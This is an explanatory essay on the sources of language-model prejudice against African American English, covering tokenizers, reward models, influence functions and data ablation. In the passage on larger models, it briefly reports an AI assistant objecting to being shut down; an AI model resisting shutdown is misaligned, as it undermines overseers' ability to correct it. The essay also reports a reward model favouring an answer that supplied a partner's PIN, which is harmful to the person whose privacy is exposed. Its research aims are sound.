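A tokenizer cuts text into tokens. Its vocabulary contains the strings that were most useful for dividing up a sample of text, so it keeps common words whole and splits rarer spellings. "Building" might be one token, while "buildin'" becomes "build", "in" and the apostrophe. In Yang's comparison of seven tokenizers, from GPT-2's to GPT-5's, AAE tweets averaged 0.07 more tokens per word than their SAE translations.

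That difference is small and doesn't affect every nonstandard variety. Yang also used texts that software had converted from SAE into five other varieties. Appalachian English, AAE and Chicano English took more tokens than SAE, but Indian and Singaporean English took fewer. Yang points out that the varieties with higher token counts are spoken by groups with lower average incomes. With only five varieties, that could easily be a coincidence.

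To test whether the tokenizer causes the accuracy gap between SAE and AAE, Yang gave nine models the same problems one character at a time. *Broken Tokens?* (2025) reports that a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters kept 90.8 percent of its usual performance on text split this way, across 20 benchmarks. If the tokenizer's way of splitting words caused the gap, the gap should have shrunk in Yang's test. It widened in five models and narrowed in four, which is no clear change.

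This result rules out harm from the tokenizer only while the models are answering. All nine models were trained on text split by their normal tokenizers, and switching to characters afterwards can't undo that. To rule out harm during training, researchers would have to train otherwise identical models with different tokenizers.

Yang also trained a simple classifier to guess a problem's dialect from a model's internal state as it answered. The classifier was right at least 99 percent of the time with normal tokens and at least 86 percent with characters. So the models still carry information about the dialect when they answer, even in math problems, where dialect is irrelevant. A prejudiced judgment would need that information, but having it doesn't make a model prejudiced.

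### Pretraining

To study pretraining, Yang measured the loss of nine base models, which have had no post-training, on both versions of each problem. All nine had a higher loss on the AAE version, by an average of 0.56 nats (natural-log units). Since *e*^0.56 is about 1.75, the models typically gave the correct next token about 1.75 times as much probability in the SAE version as in the AAE version.

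Yang then tested whether the two versions would change a model in the same way if it trained on them. A document's gradient gives the direction in which that document would push the model. The cosine similarity of two gradients *g* is

$$\mathrm{sim}(a,b)=\frac{g_a\cdot g_b}{\lVert g_a\rVert\,\lVert g_b\rVert}$$

The similarity is 1 if the two documents' gradients point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they point in opposite directions. In a model with only two parameters, the gradients (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a similarity of 0.96. Real gradients contain billions of numbers, so Yang compressed each one to 8,192 numbers using a method that roughly preserves the similarities.

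The method comes from Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*, who used it to study whether two documents with the same meaning act as duplicates in training. If meaning were all that mattered, the AAE and SAE versions of a problem should have very similar gradients. Yang found that they were less similar than two unrelated SAE problems:

| Compared with an SAE problem | Average similarity |
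|---|---|
| A different SAE problem | 0.57 |
| The same problem with 5% of characters swapped | 0.50 |
| The same problem with 5% extra characters | 0.47 |
| The same problem with 15% of characters missing | 0.36 |
| The same problem in AAE | 0.35 |
| The same problem with random capitals | 0.34 |
| The same problem with alternating capitals | 0.29 |

Yang takes this to mean that models learn unequally from the two dialects. Alternating capitals are a reason for caution, because they change the gradient more than AAE does even though they leave every word intact. The measure reacts strongly to surface differences in a text, whatever their cause, so a large change in the gradient is not by itself evidence of prejudice.

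The figure of 0.57 also needs explaining, because it is high for supposedly unrelated texts. Problems from one benchmark share a format, including multiple-choice answers and, in the planning problems, the same stock sentences about steps and constraints. Kazdan and colleagues instead drew their unrelated documents from a large collection of educational web pages. An AAE rewrite can change the stock wording that SAE problems share, which could put it further from its original than another SAE problem is, even if the model recognized the meaning correctly.

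A fairer baseline would pair the AAE version of one problem with the SAE version of a different one. If those pairs scored well below 0.35, the models would be responding to shared content after all. Model size may also matter. Kazdan and colleagues found that in weaker models a translation could be less similar to its original than an unrelated document was, and that texts with the same meaning became more alike as models became more capable. Yang's largest base model had 12 billion parameters, so the dialect gap could be smaller in leading chatbots.

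If the gap is real, it could matter for prejudice because what a model learns from SAE would carry over poorly to AAE. A model that learned from SAE examples not to call people lazy might not apply the lesson to someone who writes "he be tired", though Yang did not test this.

### Post-training

In post-training, many developers use a reward model, a program that scores possible answers. They train it on people's choices between pairs of answers, then train the chatbot to write answers that score highly. A reward model that gives AAE lower scores could therefore pass that bias on to the chatbot.

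*Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 reward models on 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer, and used software to convert the prompts and answers into AAE. All 17 models picked the better answer less often in AAE, by an average of 4 percentage points, and the drop was statistically significant in 12 of them. One model gave its highest score to a refusal when the prompt was "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" but favored an answer that supplied a PIN when the prompt was "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

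All 17 models also scored SAE answers above the AAE versions of the same answers. They may partly have been penalizing awkward writing, because AAE speakers had rated text from the conversion software only about 3 out of 5 for naturalness. The researchers also tried 2,365 pairs in which people had written both versions. Six models scored SAE higher, nine scored AAE higher, and two showed no clear difference. Reward models normally score responses to a prompt, and these texts had none, so this result isn't conclusive either.

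Even when the prompt was in AAE, every model scored an SAE answer above an AAE one. This would push chatbots toward replying in SAE, which some AAE speakers may want. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which AAE speakers rated an AAE chatbot lower than an SAE one on qualities such as trustworthiness.

Yang gave ten reward models the ReDial problems with their correct answers. Only the dialect of the problem varied, so the scores should have been equal. On average, the models scored SAE slightly higher for algorithm problems and AAE slightly higher for logic and planning, with no significant difference for math. Yang concludes that reward models are too inconsistent to correct dialect gaps that arise in pretraining. This inconsistency also makes them an unlikely main cause of the prejudice, which goes in the same direction in nearly every test.

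Yang also had the reward models score single tokens as answers to the question "What, in one word or subword, is the greatest thing ever?" Tokens found only in the dialect texts, such as "wanna" and "lil", scored higher than tokens found only in the SAE texts, such as "Calculate" and "regardless". This is probably weak evidence about dialect, since "Calculate" would be an odd answer in any variety.

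A disparity in a reward model may also have started in the existing language model from which developers usually build it. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) showed that reward models keep some of the leanings of the models they are built on. Those built on Google's Gemma gave relatively high scores to words such as "love", and those built on Meta's Llama to words such as "freedom". The pretrained models already differed in the same way. When the researchers trained both kinds of reward model on the same human preferences, evening out the difference took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more. A similar gap between Alibaba's Qwen and the other two remained even then.

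One cause in the pretraining text could therefore produce a disparity at every later stage. This is the biggest weakness in the argument from stages, because measuring a disparity at each stage doesn't show that each stage adds to it.

Some evidence suggests that post-training contributes separately. Ryan, Held and Diyi Yang (2024) found in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* that training on human preferences created disparities between English dialects. *The Dialect Tax* also includes two reward models that the research institute Ai2 built from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama. The one built from the base version favored SAE problems, and the one built from the instruction-trained version favored AAE problems. Instruction training appears to have reversed the preference, which inheritance from pretraining alone wouldn't explain.

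### How much comes from pretraining?

Researchers can compare the effects of pretraining and later training by swapping the later training between models. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) did this for cognitive biases in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*. Cognitive biases are systematic departures from rational choice, such as preferring a treatment with a 90 percent survival rate to one with a 10 percent mortality rate, although the two are equally good.

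The researchers took two pretrained models, OLMo and T5, and the instruction data that developers had used for each. They trained each model on each dataset three times, with different random settings each time, and scored the resulting models on 32 biases. If the biases came from the instruction data, models trained on the same instruction data should have had similar scores. If they came from pretraining, the scores should have depended mainly on the pretrained model.

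Pretraining mattered more than instruction data. The researchers measured this with the silhouette score, which is 1 for perfectly separate groups and about 0 for groups that overlap. Grouping the models by pretraining gave a score of 0.104, compared with 0.028 for grouping by instruction data and 0.014 for random groups. Even 0.104 is low, so the groups overlapped a lot. The same pattern appeared in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had trained.

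Itzhak and colleagues saved computing power by training only a small set of added parameters, which may have limited how much the instruction data could change OLMo and T5. The Llama 2 and Mistral versions had full training, so this limit can't be the whole explanation. But OLMo and T5 also differ in size and design, so "pretraining" in this experiment covers more than the choice of text. A few of the 32 biases, such as stereotyping, concern attitudes to other people, but none is specifically about dialect.

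If prejudice against dialect speakers works the same way, the training stages don't contribute equally, and the third view has to rely mainly on the pretraining text. That view could still be right, because a bias from pretraining could come from millions of ordinary pages or from a few thousand parodies. Itzhak and colleagues suggest finding and excluding harmful training examples as one possible remedy. That would help only if a manageable number of examples caused most of the harm.

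### Is the dialect tax a form of prejudice?

Kondapally and colleagues asked models to judge people, but Yang did not. Yang's tests measured whether a model solved a problem, how well it predicted the text, how training on the text would change it, and how it scored an answer. Wu and colleagues came somewhat closer to testing such judgments by having six models label the sentiment of posts. Among posts that a model labeled the same in two AAE versions, 13 to 48 percent got a different label in SAE, depending on the model. But sentiment describes the post, and a model could misread a post's tone without judging its writer unfavorably.

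Uncertainty about the next token doesn't fully explain the accuracy gap. Character noise made Yang's models nearly as uncertain as AAE did, but accuracy fell by 3.09 points on AAE and by no more than 1.23 points on noisy or translated text.

If prediction difficulty also caused the prejudice, the varieties hardest to predict should bring out the strongest stereotypes. Yang's figures and those of Hofmann and colleagues allow a rough check. In the table, a prediction difficulty of 2 means the correct next token typically gets half the probability it would get in SAE.

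| Variety | Prediction cost | Stereotype strength |
|---|---|---|
| Indian English | 3.99 | 0.006 |
| AAE | 3.13 | 0.029 |
| Appalachian English | 2.10 | 0.015 |

Indian English was the hardest to predict and brought out almost none of the stereotype. The two studies used different models and texts. The stereotypes were also about African Americans, so Indian English might bring out others. Still, the comparison agrees with the 2024 results for randomly damaged tweets.

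Yang trained no models, and acknowledges that the experiments therefore can't identify when in training the disparities arise. Researchers could still use some of the same methods to study prejudice, by applying matched guise probing to a model with normal tokens and with characters, and to the same model before and after post-training. If "lazy" stayed equally associated with AAE throughout, neither the tokenizer's word pieces nor post-training would explain much of the prejudice.

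### What the three views predict

If the third view is correct, removing a small group of documents from the training data should not eliminate most of the prejudice. This prediction makes the view testable. Without it, the view would be impossible to refute, because its supporters could count every failed search for a source as evidence and call any source that did turn up one contributor among many.

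The table below gives the predictions of each view in its pure form, although the truth may be a mixture. "Influence" means how much a document contributed to the prejudice. Timing can't separate demeaning portrayals from selection, since both would act during pretraining, but it can test whether every stage of training adds to the prejudice. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that other social biases appear early in pretraining and then change little.

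| Test | Demeaning portrayals | Selection of text | No single source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is influence concentrated in few documents? | Yes, mainly in text that mocks or demeans dialect speakers | Somewhat, in the lyrics, imitation and other dialect text that filters leave | No, many ordinary documents each contribute a little |
| What does removing a demeaning source do? | Prejudice falls a lot | Prejudice falls a little, because ordinary dialect writing is still scarce | Prejudice hardly changes |
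| What does adding ordinary dialect writing do? | Prejudice falls only if the new text outweighs the demeaning text | Prejudice falls a lot | Comprehension improves, but prejudice hardly changes |
| When does the prejudice appear? | In pretraining, as the model learns from demeaning text | In pretraining, as the model learns the dialect from a distorted sample | Early in pretraining, with more added at each later stage |

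## Can the influential documents be found?

If a few thousand parody pages caused most of a model's prejudice against dialect speakers, researchers should be able to find them. The most direct test is to leave out one document, retrain the model and compare the prejudice in the two versions, but doing this for billions of documents would take too much computation, and one document's effect would usually be lost in the random variation between training runs. Researchers use data attribution methods to try to estimate these effects without retraining. The most studied is the influence function, a formula that estimates how a model's output would change if a document were removed from the training text or given more weight.

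Researchers have used influence functions to trace gender bias, toxic text and grammatical knowledge back to training text. A short search of the literature found no study that has done this for dialect prejudice, though it may have missed one. Results on other behaviors give a fair idea of how well the existing tools would perform.

### What would change if one document were missing?

Suppose that a model has trained on *n* documents until no small change to its parameters *θ* would lower the average loss. Let *L*(*z*, *θ*) be the loss on a document *z*, and let *f*(*θ*) be the behavior of interest, such as how much more probable "lazy" is after AAE than after SAE. The effect of removing *z* follows in four steps:

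1. At the end of training, the gradients of all *n* documents add up to zero. Otherwise, another training step would lower the loss.
2. Without *z*, the remaining gradients add up to −∇*L*(*z*, *θ*), where ∇ means "the gradient of". This isn't zero, so the old parameters are no longer the best ones for the remaining documents.
3. The parameters shift until the gradients cancel again. How far they shift depends on the Hessian *H*, a square table of numbers that shows how fast each entry of the average gradient changes as each parameter changes. A shift of Δ*θ* changes the average gradient by about *H*Δ*θ*, so the gradients cancel when *H*Δ*θ* = (1/*n*)∇*L*(*z*, *θ*). Multiplying both sides by the inverse of the Hessian, *H*⁻¹, gives the shift.
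4. If the shift is small, *f* changes by about its own gradient multiplied by the shift.

Together, these steps give

$$f(\theta_{-z})-f(\theta)\approx\frac{1}{n}\,\nabla f(\theta)^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\theta)$$

where *θ* with the subscript −*z* stands for the parameters after training without *z*. The symbol ᵀ means multiplying the matching entries of two lists and adding up the results.

Suppose a model has two parameters and 1,000 training documents. Let ∇*f* be (1, 1), and let *H* be diagonal with entries 2 and 0.5, so that *H*⁻¹ is diagonal with entries 0.5 and 2. The table compares two of the documents.

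| | Document A | Document B |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient of the loss | (−0.4, −0.1) | (−0.1, −0.4) |
| Plain product with ∇*f* | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Gradient after multiplying by *H*⁻¹ | (−0.2, −0.2) | (−0.05, −0.8) |
| Product with ∇*f* | −0.4 | −0.85 |
| Change in *f* after removal | −0.0004 | −0.00085 |

If *f* measures prejudice, removing either document would reduce it, but removing B would reduce it about twice as much. Comparing the plain gradients would not show this difference, because they leave out how sharply the loss curves. The loss curves steeply along the first parameter, so even a small shift there makes the model noticeably worse at predicting the other documents. B pushes mostly on the second parameter, where the loss curves gently, so the same push moves that parameter further than it would move the first.

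Real language models don't meet the assumptions behind this derivation. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) explains that many different parameter settings can fit the training text equally well, and that developers usually stop training before the loss reaches a minimum. The Hessian may then have no inverse. Researchers usually replace it with an approximation that never has negative curvature, and add a small positive number to the diagonal.

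The influence function estimates how the finished model would respond to a slight change in a document's weight if the model's parameters and predictions had to stay close to what they are now. It doesn't estimate how the model would have turned out if it had been trained without the document. If parodies shaped how a model represents AAE early in training, and later text built on that, the influence function could miss much of their effect.

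### Tracing bias in word embeddings

Influence functions come from 1970s statistics, and Koh and Liang brought them to deep learning in 2017. Brunet, Alkalay-Houlihan and colleagues (2018) used them in *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* to trace gender stereotypes in word embeddings to individual newspaper articles. A word embedding gives each word a list of numbers, so that words used in similar contexts get similar lists. Embeddings made from 20 years of *New York Times* articles associated men with science and women with the arts.

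The researchers estimated how much each article contributed to this association, then removed sets of articles and retrained the embeddings. The estimates predicted the measured changes almost perfectly, with an *r*² of at least 0.985 in every setup. Removing 0.07 percent of the articles reversed the association. The same articles also affected word2vec embeddings, although the researchers had used a different embedding method to choose them. Removing the 10,000 articles that contributed most, less than 1 percent of the corpus, cut the word2vec bias score from 1.35 to 0.11.

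Most of the articles that increased the bias were ordinary journalism, such as obituaries of male scientists and a list of new members of the Academy of Sciences. A search for sexist writing would not have found them. If dialect prejudice has a similar origin, a small share of the documents could be responsible even if none of them are mockery. The influence would then be concentrated, as in the first view, but would come from ordinary text, as in the third.

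There is good reason not to expect such a dramatic result for dialect. Many of the most influential articles were about astronomy or contained "hers", and "astronomy" and "hers" were the rarest words in their lists. A rare word's embedding is learned from few examples, so a handful of articles can change it a great deal. The reversal therefore partly reflects a weakness of the bias test. A test for dialect prejudice that relied on a few rare adjectives would have the same weakness.

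A word-counting method based on pointwise mutual information (PMI) was much less effective than the influence method at finding the documents responsible for the bias. Removing the ten Simple English Wikipedia articles that the influence method ranked highest cut the bias score by 40 percent, compared with only 4 percent for the ten that PMI ranked highest. PMI can be used to find which words accompany dialect in a corpus, but it may be a poor way to identify which documents shaped the model.

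### Making the calculation affordable

Word embeddings are small and simple enough for Brunet and colleagues to split the Hessian into separate blocks, one for each word. A language model's Hessian can't be split this way. For a model with 8 billion parameters, the full matrix would have 64 billion billion entries, making it far too large to store or invert.

A researcher usually has one behavior to explain and many documents to score, so it makes sense to combine ∇*f* with *H*⁻¹ once and then multiply the result by each document's gradient. Doing the multiplication in this order avoids repeating the slow Hessian calculation for every document.

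The inverse still needs an approximation. Grosse and colleagues used one called EK-FAC, which treats each layer of the model separately and approximates its curvature using two much smaller matrices. One describes the signals entering the layer, and the other describes how the loss depends on the signals leaving it. In a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the full curvature matrix would have about a trillion entries. EK-FAC needs two matrices of about a million entries each, plus about a million correction values. On a model with 810 million parameters, it was about as accurate as an older method and much faster. With it, the researchers could study models with up to 52 billion parameters, while the largest model in earlier work of this kind had 300 million.

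The search also requires a gradient for every document, which takes roughly as much computation as training on all of them once more. Grosse and colleagues reduced this work by scoring each document for dozens of behaviors at a time, but they still searched only a fraction of the training text and probably missed some of the most influential passages.

Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, searched a whole corpus with a method called TrackStar. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on C4 and, much as Yang later did, compressed the gradients, keeping 65,536 numbers for each of the 365 million passages. The resulting index takes up 87 terabytes and requires a lot of computation to build, but researchers can reuse it for new questions. Since C4 contains tens of thousands of AAE documents, an index like this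 would be a good place to start looking for the sources of dialect prejudice.

TrackStar also scales every gradient to the same length. Otherwise, long and irrelevant passages dominate the results because their gradients are large. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) proposes a method that avoids computing a gradient for each document. The method trains one copy of the model toward an output and another away from it, then compares the two copies' losses on the training text. It can also trace the style of an output, and its estimates agreed well with results from models retrained from scratch.

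### Why searching for similar text gives different answers

Searching the corpus for text that resembles an output takes far less computation than any of these methods and doesn't require access to the model. For example, a search for a known Ebonics parody can show whether C4 contains a copy, but not whether the copy affected the model.

Chang and colleagues compared TrackStar with BM25, a standard search method that ranks documents by the words they share with a query and gives more weight to rare words. They used about 5,400 facts, such as the country a college is in, and retrieved the top passages for each from all of C4. Two measures test whether the passages state the fact. The reciprocal rank is 1 divided by the position of the first passage that states it, so it is one half if that passage is second. The last column shows how much the model's probability for the right answer rose,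 on average, after one extra training step on a retrieved passage.

| Method | Average reciprocal rank | Facts stated somewhere in the top ten | Rise in probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.687 | 84.5% | 0.83 points |
| TrackStar | 0.338 | 51.5% | 2.11 points |

Plain text search was much better than TrackStar at finding passages that state a fact, but TrackStar was better at finding passages that change the model's answer. The last column favors TrackStar somewhat, because TrackStar uses gradients and the effect of a single training step is very close to what a gradient predicts. The column also measures the effect of seeing a passage again rather than the effect of never having seen it.

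Passages that influence a model without stating the fact are especially relevant to research on prejudice. When the model correctly answered that a man named Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, the top passage was about a different Alemayehu, a political scientist in California. The model may have inferred a nationality from the first name. Inferring someone's character from their dialect is a similar shortcut, and it could come from text that contains no statements about dialect speakers. But some of the top passages were probably errors. For the fact that Cadillac was formed in Detroit, the top result was a page about a podcast on 1990s nostalgia.

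Larger models seem to be influenced less by training passages that only share words with their output. Grosse and colleagues examined a reply in which an AI assistant objects to being shut down. In their smallest model, the most influential passages shared words with the reply, such as "continue" and "existing", and one was about Anglican bishops after the American Revolution. In the 52-billion-parameter model, the most influential passage was a scene from a science fiction novel in which a ship's computer, Hal, talks to a crew that is about to leave it behind. Fiction can thus influence a behavior through its theme, so a large model could learn contempt for dialect speakers from novels whose spellings look nothing like modern AAE. A search for AAE features would miss those novels.

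### How reliable are the estimates?

The most convincing test is to remove the documents that a method ranks highest, retrain the model and see whether its behavior changes more than it does after removing other documents. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran this test on grammar in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*. They trained five small models of 67 million parameters each on 2.4 million sentences from Wikipedia. They tested 15 grammatical patterns with pairs of sentences, such as one ending correctly in "noticed themselves" and one ending incorrectly in "noticed herself".

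For each pattern, the researchers ranked every training sentence by its influence on the models' preference for the correct version. They set aside the sentences that directly contained the pattern and removed the 60,000 most influential of the rest, about 2.5 percent of the corpus. For comparison, they trained other models without 60,000 random sentences of similar length and word frequency, or without the 60,000 that BM25 ranked highest.

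Removing the influential sentences hurt accuracy more than removing the random ones for all 15 patterns and in all five models. Averaged over the models, the extra loss ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12. It was also larger than the loss from removing the BM25 sentences. Removing the sentences chosen for one pattern lowered accuracy on that pattern by a median of 11.4 points, but on another pattern by only 0.3 points.

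Sentences that contained a pattern made up a median of only 5.7 percent of the 60,000 most influential ones. The other influential sentences often had something in common with the pattern. For the 11 patterns where the researchers could make the comparison, these sentences met the pattern's structural conditions at a median of 4.7 times the rate of random sentences. For instance, "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves" helped the models with a more complicated sentence about patients. If prejudice works the same way, text that directly mocks AAE speakers might be a small part of what makes a model prejudiced against them. Text about other kinds of "bad" English could also contribute, which would fit the models' broader prejudice against nonstandard speech.

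The study shows that influence functions can find groups of sentences that matter. It doesn't show that the ranking within a group is right, or that the scores predict how large the change will be. Dolma is also on a very different scale, since 2.5 percent of its documents would be more than 60 million.

Results for toxic text are less encouraging, and toxicity is closer to prejudice than grammar is. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment by Coalson and colleagues on a model with 160 million parameters. Removing the 10 percent of documents with the most influence on toxic output reduced toxicity by at most 10 percent. Removing half the documents reduced it by 33 percent but made the model clearly worse at predicting ordinary text.

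Some documents scored highly because they contained toxic passages, others because of stray words in harmless text, and others because they shared common function words with the toxic examples. Coalson and colleagues therefore subtracted the gradient for non-toxic examples and scored individual tokens instead of whole documents. They then penalized small clusters of high-scoring tokens during training, about 2 percent of tokens in all. This reduced toxicity by a factor of 4 to 10 with little loss of fluency.

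This problem is harder with dialect because function words such as "be" and "ain't" are some of the features that bring out the stereotypes, so a researcher can't simply discard documents that share function words with the test sentences. The subtraction would have to remove the influence of dialect grammar in general while keeping the connection between that grammar and judgments of people.

Groups of documents present another difficulty. The usual method adds up the individual influences, which ignores how the documents interact. Two copies of the same parody may teach a model little more than one copy, while two different texts may reinforce each other. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, add a term for these interactions. For a group *S*, let *u* be the sum of *H*⁻¹∇*L*(*z*, *θ*) over its documents, and let *H* with the subscript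 *f* be the curvature of the measured behavior. The estimate becomes

$$f(\theta_{-S})-f(\theta)\approx\frac{1}{n}\,\nabla f(\theta)^{\top}u+\frac{1}{2n^2}\,u^{\top}H_f\,u$$

The correction term grows with the square of the group's size when the documents are alike. In the two-parameter example, if 10 of the documents are copies of document B and *f* has a curvature of 1 along each parameter, the simple sum predicts a change of −0.0085, and the correction is less than half a percent of that. With 100 copies, the sum predicts −0.085 and the correction is 0.0032, or nearly 4 percent. For the prejudice measure, nobody knows in advance whether the correction would be positive or negative, because the measure can curve either way.

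Heo and colleagues tested the formula on six combinations of dataset and small model, using groups of very similar examples, for which simple sums work worst. In every case, the new estimates matched the order of the retraining results better than simple sums did, raising the rank correlation by as much as 0.67. The models were much simpler than language models, though, and the tasks included recognizing handwritten digits. They also used the method to choose training examples for Llama 3.1 8B, where selecting by the simple sum gave worse examples than selecting at random.

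The choice of method also matters, according to *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026). Schoenegger and Roth compared 12 methods that use gradients, a model's internal states, embeddings or shared words. They fine-tuned seven models on five tasks and had each method score 1,000 documents. Then they tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two documents another method would rank higher, where guessing would be right half the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75 percent only when both methods used the same kind of information, and it rarely exceeded 65 percent when they used different kinds.

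Even among gradient-based methods, the full document rankings from influence functions had almost no correlation with those from plain gradient products, although the methods agreed more about pairs. Schoenegger and Roth did not remove documents and retrain, so their comparison can't show which method is right. Without a retraining test, a list of "the most influential documents" from a single method is weak evidence about where a prejudice comes from.

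### Designing a query for dialect prejudice

An influence function can trace any behavior that changes smoothly with the parameters. Accuracy doesn't, because a tiny change in the parameters usually leaves every right answer right and every wrong answer wrong. Dai and colleagues had to replace accuracy with a smooth measure based on probabilities. The score that Hofmann and colleagues use in matched guise probing is already smooth. If *q*(*x*) is that score for the word *x*, a suitable query is

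$$f(\theta)=\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{x\in T}q(x)-\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{x\in C}q(x)$$

where *T* is a set of stigmatizing words, such as "lazy" and "ignorant", and *C* is a set of control words. The bars mean the number of words in the set. A document has contributed to the prejudice if removing it would lower *f*.

The experience of Brunet and colleagues suggests that the control words should be about as common as the stigmatizing words, so that a few documents with rare words don't dominate the results. Some control words should also be unpleasant without belonging to the stereotype. Otherwise the query may find text that makes a model associate AAE with unpleasant words in general, rather than with laziness or ignorance in particular. A researcher could then repeat the calculation, leaving out one word at a time. If leaving out "dirty" completely changed the top documents, the original ones would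 mostly be evidence about that word rather than about the stereotype as a whole.

Dialect comprehension needs a separate control. A document full of AAE will change how a model responds to AAE in many ways, so it may get a high score even if it has little to do with prejudice. Let *c*(*θ*) measure how well the model predicts AAE compared with SAE, a rough stand-in for comprehension. The part of ∇*f* that overlaps with ∇*c* can then be subtracted:

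$$\nabla f_{\text{adj}}=\nabla f-\frac{\nabla f^{\top}H^{-1}\nabla c}{\nabla c^{\top}H^{-1}\nabla c}\,\nabla c$$

With this adjusted gradient in place of ∇*f*, a document whose only effect was to improve the model's predictions of AAE would score zero.

The adjustment can change which documents seem responsible. In the two-parameter example, let ∇*c* be (0, 1), so that comprehension depends only on the second parameter. The fraction in the formula is then 1, and the adjusted gradient is (1, 0). Removing document A changes the adjusted measure by −0.0002, and removing document B changes it by −0.00005. Document B had seemed twice as influential as A, but most of its effect was on comprehension. After the adjustment, A is four times as influential as B.

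This adjustment could also remove too much. If a model learned AAE mainly from parodies, it would have learned the dialect and the contempt from the same text, and subtracting one might hide the other. Reporting the results with and without the adjustment would be safer. Running the query again with Appalachian English or misspelled SAE would help separate documents that create prejudice against AAE specifically from those that create a broader prejudice against nonstandard writing.

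The order of phrases also affects the results. Grosse and colleagues found that a training passage had a significant influence only if the phrases related to the prompt came before those related to the answer. Matched guise prompts put the dialect before the judgment, so the query would tend to find text in which a character speaks and the narrator then calls him ignorant, and could miss text that describes an ignorant man before quoting him. For some prompts, researchers should put the judgment first and measure the probability of the dialect text that follows.

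Researchers could also estimate how documents change the relationships between a model's internal features and its behavior. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr, 2026) built a simple model of how 75 internal features of Llama 3.2 3B relate to its refusals, then estimated how 200 fine-tuning examples would change those relationships. Many examples mainly affected features they weren't meant to change. A similar analysis might show whether a document strengthens the link between dialect and judgments of intelligence, or only changes how the model represents informal writing. But the simple model predicted refusals correctly only 64 to 70 percent of the time, so it left out much of what determined Llama's behavior.

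The query needs a model with a public training corpus, such as OLMo, and should use the version from before post-training. It should also score short passages, because a few demeaning lines in a novel or forum thread could be missed among thousands of harmless ones. People who don't know the scores could then sort the top passages into categories such as parody, fiction, lyrics, grammar advice and news. For comparison, they would also need to sort a random set of passages with a similar amount of dialect. If parody made up 30 percent of both sets, there would be no sign that it was especially influential.

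Finally, the researcher would have to retrain the model without the top passages and measure the prejudice with tweets and adjectives that weren't part of the query. Dai and colleagues trained 270 models for their tests, which took about 5,700 hours on graphics processors. A study of one behavior could use just 20, with five starting points for each of four versions of the corpus (complete, without the influential passages, without random ones, and without those that a text search ranks highest). At the grammar study's median of 23 hours per model, that comes to 460 hours. However, a model this small, trained only on Wikipedia, might not show the prejudice at all, so the study would probably need more computing time.

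### Thousands of weak influences

Looking only at the top of the ranking could give the wrong answer even if every score were correct. *LMD3* (2024) describes the "data attribution hypothesis" as the belief that specific training examples are responsible for a model's behavior, and notes that it assumes there are few such examples. If the third view is right, that assumption is false for dialect prejudice.

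Here is an invented example in which the prejudice measure is 0.10, about the level in the early models.

| Kind of text | Documents | Contribution of each | Total contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| The most influential parodies | 100 | 0.00001 | 0.001 |
| Ordinary pages that disparage "bad grammar" | 500,000 | 0.0000001 | 0.05 |

Each parody has 100 times the influence of an ordinary page, so a researcher who read only the 100 most influential documents would find parodies and conclude that they were the source of the prejudice. But removing all the parodies would reduce the prejudice by only 1 percent, while removing the ordinary pages would halve it.

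Large models seem to draw on many documents at once. In the 22-billion-parameter model that Grosse and colleagues examined, the most influential 1 percent of passages accounted for between 12 and 52 percent of the positive influence, depending on the behavior. That influence is concentrated, but 1 percent of a corpus the size of Dolma would still be 25 million documents. In the eight cases for which they plotted the highest scores, no single passage would have raised the log probability of the model's whole answer by more than 1, and scores above 0.1 were rare. Grosse and colleagues concluded that the answers came from "the collective contributions of many training examples".

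Researchers can estimate the total influence of each kind of text without scoring the whole corpus. For grammar advice, for example, they could score a random sample of pages and multiply the average score by the total number of such pages. This works badly if a few pages have enormous scores, since the sample will probably miss them. Grosse and colleagues found that, for some behaviors, the scores were so uneven that the distribution they fitted to the highest ones had infinite variance. A careful study would therefore search the whole corpus for the most influential passages and use random samples only for the rest.

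The totals must include negative scores, because Chesnutt's stories or everyday posts by AAE speakers might reduce the prejudice, and because some of the positive scores may be noise that negative scores cancel out. Random errors mostly cancel in a large sum, but systematic ones, such as a tendency to give high scores to any text with the right function words, would add up across half a million pages.

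If retraining without the top 10,000 passages left the prejudice unchanged, the result would also be hard to interpret. The prejudice's sources might be widely spread, or the influence function might have picked the wrong passages. Matlin and colleagues recommend comparing the estimates with retrained small models before rejecting an explanation. Without that check, supporters of the third view could mistake a failure of the method for evidence that there is no source to find.

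## Does removing a whole source change the prejudice?

The most direct way to test whether a source such as Reddit, song lyrics or old books makes a model prejudiced is to retrain the model without that source and compare the two versions. Researchers call this source ablation. Unlike an influence function, it measures what happens when the text is missing. No published study seems to have done it for dialect prejudice, but Yahia and colleagues have done it for other social biases.

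### What a removal experiment measures

A model trained on a corpus without Reddit gets less text as well as different text. Isonuma and Titov (2024), in *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models*, argue that this exaggerates the influence of large sources, so they train both versions for the same number of steps. The influence of a source *Z* on a test text *z* is then

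$$I(Z)=L(z,\theta_{-Z})-L(z,\theta)$$

where *L* is the loss, *θ* stands for the parameters after training on everything, and the subscript −*Z* marks the version trained without the source. If the test text is toxic and *I* is positive, the source had been making toxic text more probable.

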